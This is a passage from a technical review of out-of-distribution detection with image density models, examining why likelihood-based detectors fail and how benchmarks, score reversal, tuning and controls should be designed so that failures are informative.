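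Ding and colleagues compare encoders and detectors and show that likelihood can perform well, but they don't vary the quality of the density estimate while keeping the encoder fixed. Li and colleagues do this within one family of models and show that improving the fit need not improve detection. The two findings are compatible, because a density model may detect well on DINOv2 features while one with a slightly worse fit detects even better.

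The two results conflict only if we read Ding and colleagues as claiming that a more accurate density generally makes a better detector. Even then, the mixture experiment doesn't show how well the true density would detect, because using one Gaussian per class is a simplification and the fitted mixture may be far from the true distribution of the features. A diffusion model could fit the same features much better and also detect better than any mixture on Li and colleagues' curve. A direct test would train density models of increasing accuracy on one set of features and compare their AUROCs on several out-distributions.

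Learned features also have a limit that no density model can overcome, because an encoder can map images of different classes to the same features. When Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise only aeroplanes, cats and trucks, its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, even though the supports of cat and dog images may well be disjoint in pixel space. A detector based on distance in feature space had an AUROC of 0.537 on dogs.

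### What a successful repair can show

Zhang and colleagues' counting example makes the problem with inferring causes from repairs precise. In that example, a model gives each of 10,000 items from the out-distribution slightly more probability than each of one million others, so density scoring ranks the two groups in the wrong order. Now add a background model that spreads half its probability evenly over each group. The ratio of the two models is

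$$\frac{0.99\times10^{-6}}{0.5\times10^{-6}}=1.98\quad\text{for the million,}\qquad \frac{10^{-6}}{0.5\times10^{-4}}=0.02\quad\text{for the 10,000.}$$

If the true distribution contains only the million items, the model is wrong about the other 10,000, and the ratio raises the AUROC from 0 to 1. If instead the model is exactly right and the true distribution produces the 10,000 items 1% of the time, the ratio raises the AUROC from 0.005 to 0.995. The ratio is calculated from the same numbers in both cases and works almost equally well. With house numbers, the disputed probability may be as small as $10^{-307}$, so no experiment could distinguish the two results.

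Likelihood ratios, the complexity correction, DoSE, the typicality test and the intrinsic-dimension detector all share this ambiguity, because they use the trained model's outputs, which are the same whatever the true density is. Outlier exposure changes the model by adding information about what to flag, which could correct an error in the density estimate or introduce one that helps detection. Learned features change the coordinates, the available information and the difficulty of the estimate at the same time, so their success is even harder to attribute to one cause.

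WAIC does give evidence of estimation error, because it can improve on the average likelihood only if the models disagree, and at least some of them must then be wrong. But the disagreement doesn't show whether they overestimate or underestimate the likelihood of out-of-distribution images. Five models might give an image of a house number log-likelihoods 2,000 to 3,000 nats above that of a typical CIFAR-10 image, and WAIC would flag it because of the variance. The true value could still lie within that range. In that case, density scoring would fail even with a perfect model, and WAIC would fail too because perfect models wouldn't disagree.

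## How to evaluate a detector so that a failure is informative

Both accounts are compatible with a repair that works and with a detector that fails. A low AUROC may come from the density, the scoring rule, the test images, or settings chosen for other images. Researchers can rule out some of these causes by settling a few choices before they look at the result.

### Say what the detector should flag

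No score beats guessing on every out-distribution, so an AUROC means little until the researchers say which out-distributions matter for the intended use. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) distinguishes two purposes, finding new classes and catching the classifier's mistakes. For the first purpose, a blurred photograph of a dog is in-distribution if the classifier recognises dogs, because it still shows a dog. For the second, it is in-distribution only if the classifier labels it correctly. Someone looking for a faulty camera would want to flag the photograph even if the classifier labelled it correctly.

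Whether an AUROC is good depends on which images the detector is supposed to flag. SITN's average AUROC of 0.85 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images is good if the detector should flag corruption, but it means many false alarms if corrupted images still count as in-distribution.

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark that standardises datasets and metrics, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) note that even theoretical work lacked a formal definition of an out-distribution, and propose one for pairs of an image and its label. $Q$ is an out-distribution for $P$ if, for every $\delta<1$, some region holds more than $\delta$ of $Q$'s probability and an arbitrarily small amount of $P$'s. For digital images with one correct label each, this means that $P$ gives zero probability to everything $Q$ produces. The definition thus assumes that the true density would work, which the error account has to argue for. An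 evaluation that adopts it can therefore test only the model.

The test images also have to belong to the stated family. If a share $c$ of the supposed OOD images are really in-distribution, a perfect detector has an AUROC of only $1-c/2$, or 0.95 if $c$ is 10%. *In or Out?* (2023), which introduced the NINCO test set, reports that many detectors work better than researchers had thought once such images are removed.

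In-distribution test sets have the opposite problem, because some of their images are OOD. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) examined 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier relabelling project had assigned to none of the 1,000 classes. They confirmed that 655 belong to no class, including a Denison barb (a fish) labelled "electric ray". Another 962 showed one of the classes, and 980 remained ambiguous. At least 1.3% of the 50,000 validation images are therefore OOD relative to the 1,000 classes.

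ImageNet's collection process produced images from outside its intended classes at a rate well above zero, which is relevant to what "the CIFAR-10 distribution" could contain. This doesn't show that CIFAR-10's process would produce house numbers, since more than half of the 655 images show something closely related to the labeled class.

### Test each pair in both directions

Swapping the two datasets shows whether a score uses the training data at all. A score that ignores the training data ranks the images the same way whichever dataset is in-distribution, so an AUROC of $a$ in one direction becomes $1-a$ in the other, and the two average 0.5. For example, PNG file size has an AUROC of 0.077 with CIFAR-10 as the training set and SVHN as the out-distribution. Reversing the roles gives 0.923, which makes file size look like an excellent detector.

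Likelihood does little better by this measure. The flow-matching models in *The Signal in the Noise* had AUROCs of 0.105 and 0.980 in the two directions, an average of 0.54. The near-perfect result for the SVHN model therefore comes mostly from house numbers being smooth. SITN averages 0.97 on the same pair.

Chen and colleagues tested pairs of datasets in both directions. They found by accident that, for 99.8% of the images, the model trained on the image's own dataset gave it a higher likelihood than the other model did. Using the ratio of the two likelihoods as the score gave an average AUROC close to 1. The two models together can therefore distinguish the datasets, but this score is impractical because it needs a model of the out-distribution.

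An evaluation should also report individual results alongside averages. Likelihood has an AUROC of 0.98 for CelebA against LSUN and 0.02 for CelebA against SVHN, which average to 0.5 and would look like guessing. Detectors based on classifiers can also be uneven. Chen and colleagues found one with an AUROC of 0.982 for SVHN against CIFAR-10 and 0.382 for Omniglot against FashionMNIST.

### Why reversing a bad score is not a repair

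The PixelCNN++ models that Zhang and colleagues trained on FashionMNIST had an AUROC of 0.097 on MNIST. Flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones would raise the AUROC to $1-0.097=0.903$ without retraining the models or introducing a new idea.

The reversed detector would then treat anything with a low likelihood as normal, including static. The experiment with PixelCNN++ covers only digits, but *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) tested a VAE trained on the same clothing images against many datasets. The last column shows what reversing the VAE's score would do.

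| Out-distribution | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.161 | 0.839 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 0.626 | 0.374 |
| NotMNIST | 0.980 | 0.020 |
| SVHN | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Equal mixture of ten datasets | 0.869 | 0.131 |

*Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) reports nearly the same results for another VAE, with AUROCs of 0.165 on MNIST and 1.000 on noise. Reversing the score fixes detection on the dataset pair that prompted the reversal but makes it much worse on nearly all the others.

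The direction of a score, meaning whether high or low values mark an image as out-of-distribution, is a setting, and here it was chosen using the test result. Choosing the better direction after seeing the result guarantees an AUROC of at least 0.5 on any single pair of datasets, even for a useless score. More elaborate corrections have more settings, so the benchmark has more influence on the result.

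The choice of dataset pairs can have the same effect. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) uses four pairs that researchers consider challenging, each in one direction. PixelCNN's likelihood has AUROCs of 0.074, 0.361, 0.113 and 0.602 on them, an average of 0.29. Reversing the likelihood would raise the average to 0.71. A score can therefore do well on a benchmark made up of known failures of likelihood simply by disagreeing with likelihood.

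### Keep the test images out of tuning

The remedy is to choose the direction, the background model and every other setting before seeing the test images. Zhang, Yang and colleagues provide separate OOD images for tuning, from categories that do not appear in the OOD test sets. For CIFAR-10, these are 1,000 images from 20 categories of Tiny ImageNet. They note that earlier papers tuned on test images. They also note that in the first version of their own benchmark, training outliers shared categories with the test set, which turns detection into ordinary classification.

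A detector tuned on one set of out-of-distribution images may do much worse on others. Choi, Yoon and colleagues used as a baseline the ratio of a model's likelihood to that of a second model trained on corrupted data, and picked the settings with the highest AUROC on MNIST. With Glow trained on FashionMNIST, the ratio scored 0.850 on MNIST, but 0.147 on SVHN and 0.005 on constant images, neither of which they had used to choose the settings.

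*Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) marks the ratio's published AUROC of 0.994 on clothing against digits as "tuned", and gives 0.826 for its own method with default settings. The comparison is uneven because only the ratio's result is marked as tuned. The paper also reports failing to reproduce the 0.994 with the released code.

Using separate outliers for validation reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because settings that suit Tiny ImageNet may not suit images of house numbers. Li and colleagues found the same with features. The feature directions that best separated one out-distribution did worse on others.

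### Report single inputs and batches separately

A detector that screens inputs for a classifier has to judge each input separately. Other uses, such as checking whether a hospital has changed its scanner, allow it to pool many inputs. Results for the two tasks are not comparable, because averaging over many inputs makes even a weak score look strong.

Suppose that a score is Gaussian with the same standard deviation for in-distribution and OOD inputs, and that the two means differ by half a standard deviation. The AUROC for single inputs is 0.64. Averaging the score over 25 inputs reduces the standard deviation to a fifth, so the AUROC rises to 0.96 for batches of 25 and above 0.999 for batches of 100, even though the score itself has not improved. If only a tenth of each suspicious batch of 25 is OOD, the AUROC falls to about 0.57.

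*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) states that its setting is batch-level, which lets a reader avoid comparing it with single-image results.

### Report held-out likelihood beside AUROC

Held-out likelihood and detection performance do not predict each other. After negative training, Zhang and colleagues' PixelCNN++ models detected digits perfectly, with almost no loss of held-out likelihood. Just and Ghosal concluded from their flow models that likelihood is uncorrelated with the potential for detection. Both measures are still worth reporting, because together they show whether a detector improved while its fit to in-distribution images collapsed, as with the fully connected Glow, or improved without losing that fit.

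This comparison assumes that the held-out and training images come from the same distribution, but for SVHN they do not. *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (Xiao, Zenn and Bamler, 2023) compares random subsets of 10,000 images using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID measures the distance between two sets of images using the means and covariances of their features in a pretrained classifier.

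| Subsets compared | SVHN | SVHN, re-split | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and training | 3.3 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| Training and test | 16.7 | 3.3 | 5.2 |

Two subsets of SVHN's training images are much closer to each other than either is to the test images. The difference barely affects classification, which may be why nobody had noticed it. But a diffusion model and a VAE trained on SVHN gave higher likelihoods to the test images than to the training images. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the test set covers part of the same distribution but contains more of the easy images. When they pooled the training and test sets and split them again at random, the new training images had slightly higher likelihoods, as expected.

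A model trained on the official SVHN split can overfit and still appear to generalise perfectly. A typicality test compares test likelihoods with an average over training images, so on this split it may flag ordinary house numbers for being too likely.

When SVHN is the out-distribution, the easier test images probably make the reversal look somewhat worse than the training images would. They can't be causing the reversal, because it also occurs with clothing and digits. The earlier estimates of how much probability Glow gives to house numbers still hold, since both averages used to calculate them come from the same test images.

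Computing the AUROC between training images and held-out images from the same dataset would catch such problems, since it should be close to 0.5. Glow's complexity-corrected score gave 0.618 on CIFAR-10. The two splits match by FID on that dataset, so the likely cause is overfitting.

### Change something that should not matter

Making a picture of a house number darker or brighter doesn't change what it shows. Choi, Yoon and colleagues multiplied the brightness of SVHN and CelebA images by factors from 0.2 to 1.8 and scored them with VAEs trained on CIFAR-10. They tested likelihood ratios with different background models, one trained on slightly blurred images and another on images with random pixel changes.

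They also tested their own score, ROSE, which estimates how much the model's parameters would have to change if the test image joined the training set. For each layer of the network, it computes

$$S(x)=s(x)^{\top}F^{-1}s(x),$$

where $s(x)$ is the gradient of the image's log-likelihood with respect to the layer's parameters and $F$ is the average of $s\,s^{\top}$ over in-distribution images. It then rescales the layers' scores and takes the largest. The table gives AUROCs.

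| Out-distribution | Score | 0.2× | 0.6× | 1× | 1.4× | 1.8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Ratio, blurred background | 0.995 | 0.982 | 0.947 | 0.638 | 0.312 |
| SVHN | Ratio, random-pixel background | 0.004 | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.208 | 0.457 |
| SVHN | ROSE | 0.809 | 0.861 | 0.907 | 0.934 | 0.965 |
| CelebA | Ratio, blurred background | 0.941 | 0.657 | 0.458 | 0.019 | 0.004 |
| CelebA | Ratio, random-pixel background | 0.010 | 0.205 | 0.333 | 0.721 | 0.870 |
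| CelebA | ROSE | 0.954 | 0.818 | 0.778 | 0.928 | 0.976 |

At normal brightness, the ratio with a blurred background appears to solve SVHN, with an AUROC of 0.947, but at 1.8 times that brightness it does worse than guessing. On CelebA, the blurred background works better for dark faces and random pixels work better for bright ones, so the choice between them would depend on which faces were tested.

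The test can't separate the effect of brightness from that of contrast, because multiplying the pixel values changes both. Choi, Yoon and colleagues also designed it to show the advantage of ROSE, which reaches only 0.526 on LSUN at normal brightness. But the collapse of the ratio is clear without comparing it to ROSE. A published AUROC on one dataset pair describes that pair at one brightness, so the range of AUROCs over such changes is more informative than the single value.

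### What current benchmarks specify

Benchmark designers now choose images more carefully. *OpenOOD* (2022), the predecessor of OpenOOD v1.5, divides out-distributions into near-OOD sets, which differ from the training set only in content, and far-OOD sets, which also differ obviously in style. People checked the images in NINCO and ImageNet-OOD by hand. NINCO has 5,879 images from 64 classes and ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 from 637, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

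For density models, however, the far group is harder than the near group. For CIFAR-10, Zhang, Yang and colleagues place CIFAR-100 in the near group and MNIST and SVHN in the far group, which they describe as easier to detect. Yet Choi, Yoon and colleagues' VAE had an AUROC of 0.000 on MNIST and 0.081 on SVHN, while the likelihoods of other models are close to chance on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, Zhang, Yang and colleagues form the groups by how well existing detectors perform, so it is circular to say that a detector fails because a dataset is near-OOD.

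Few of these benchmarks test generative detectors. The 35 methods in OpenOOD come from anomaly detection, open-set recognition, OOD detection, and work on uncertainty and data augmentation. OpenOOD v1.5 defines a detector as a score on top of a classifier, which leaves no obvious place for a density model trained on pixels alone. *OODBench* (2026) concerns large vision-language models. It counts data as OOD when they overlap negligibly in meaning with the model's training data, and supports this classification with evidence that the models perform worse on such data. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* is an exception because it computes likelihood, typicality and density of states scores from one flow-matching model, so differences between the three results come from the scores.

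Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 scores on eight ImageNet classifiers, as well as vision-language models. At the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, every combination also accepted at least 51% of their 655 OOD images. They note that other benchmarks take OOD images from other sources, so a detector may respond to differences in how people collected the pictures. Their own images avoid this, so they would be a demanding test for density models that rely on fine detail. But we would learn little about estimation error if such a model failed, because the images came from ImageNet's own collection process, and even the true density of that process need not be low on them.

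Metrics with the same name can also measure different things. Zhang, Yang and colleagues treat OOD images as the positive class, so their "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate" is the share of in-distribution images flagged when the detector flags 95% of OOD images. Rozumnyi and colleagues treat in-distribution images as positive, so their rate is the share of OOD images accepted when the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution images. If in-distribution scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores have mean 3 and standard deviation 2, the first rate is 61% and the second is 25%.

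### Controls that could separate the accounts

A good benchmark shows whether a detector works. To learn why it fails, researchers have to vary one thing while holding the rest fixed.

| Control | Outcome that favours the error account | Outcome that favours the task-definition account |
|---|---|---|
| Train on samples from a known density | The true density separates the groups, but the model does not | The true density fails too |
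| Improve the model and keep the datasets | AUROC rises as the model's error on OOD images falls | AUROC stays low even when that error is small |
| Keep the model and match OOD images to in-distribution images in complexity | Likelihood still fails | Likelihood now works |

The first control gives the clearest answer, but the choice of the known density can determine that answer in advance. Suppose each image has 1,024 pixels, each independently black with probability 0.75 and otherwise white, and we discard any image with fewer than 140 white pixels. This removes fewer than one image in $10^{17}$, so no feasible training set would reveal the rule. A network that learned the pixel probabilities perfectly would give the all-black image a probability of about $10^{-128}$, which is $10^{122}$ times that of a typical sample. The true probability of the all-black image is zero, so the error account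 is right in this example.

Without the discarding rule, the training images and the network would almost certainly be the same, but the all-black image's high probability would be correct and the task-definition account would be right. The experimenter therefore decides which account is right by including or omitting a rule that can't be detected from the data. Treating a trained Glow as the true distribution has the same weakness. Such experiments can show how a network behaves on a certain kind of data, and they are most useful when the artificial images share the smooth regions and textures of photographs.

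The second control also needs a known density, because with photographs researchers can only measure how well the model fits in-distribution images. With a known density, they could also separate the sources of error by varying the amount of training data for finite-sample error, the network's capacity for misspecification, and the length and method of training for optimisation error. Choi, Yoon and colleagues varied the width of their VAE from half to four times the standard size while keeping the datasets fixed. ROSE's AUROC on SVHN was 0.809, 0.907, 0.851 and 0.822, with no clear trend. Repeating the experiment with plain likelihood, and measuring the error on the OOD images, would give evidence on whether estimation error causes the failure.

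The third control compares the likelihoods that one fixed model assigns to real photographs from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, selected so that both sets have the same distribution of compressed sizes. If house numbers still scored as high as animals and vehicles, their smoothness could not be masking what the model had learned about content. Existing results are mixed. Likelihood barely separates CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, whose images are about equally complex, but correcting for compressed size raised Glow's AUROC on SVHN to 0.950, which suggests that matching would help there. Even if matching separated the two datasets, the model would still be wrong about house numbers if their true probability is zero, so this outcome would favour the task-definition account only weakly.

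A further control would mix two sets of real photographs so that the true density is partly known. One in every 100 images in the training distribution would be a house number, and the rest would come from CIFAR-10. By the mixture formula, the task-definition account would then hold unless the entropy of CIFAR-10 is below about 2.06 bits per dimension.

Researchers could then train ensembles with and without the added house numbers and compare the variance term of WAIC. If the models disagreed about house numbers only when trained without them, that would be evidence of estimation error in that usual setup. If they agreed equally in both cases, the result would be harder to interpret, since models with a shared bias would also agree.
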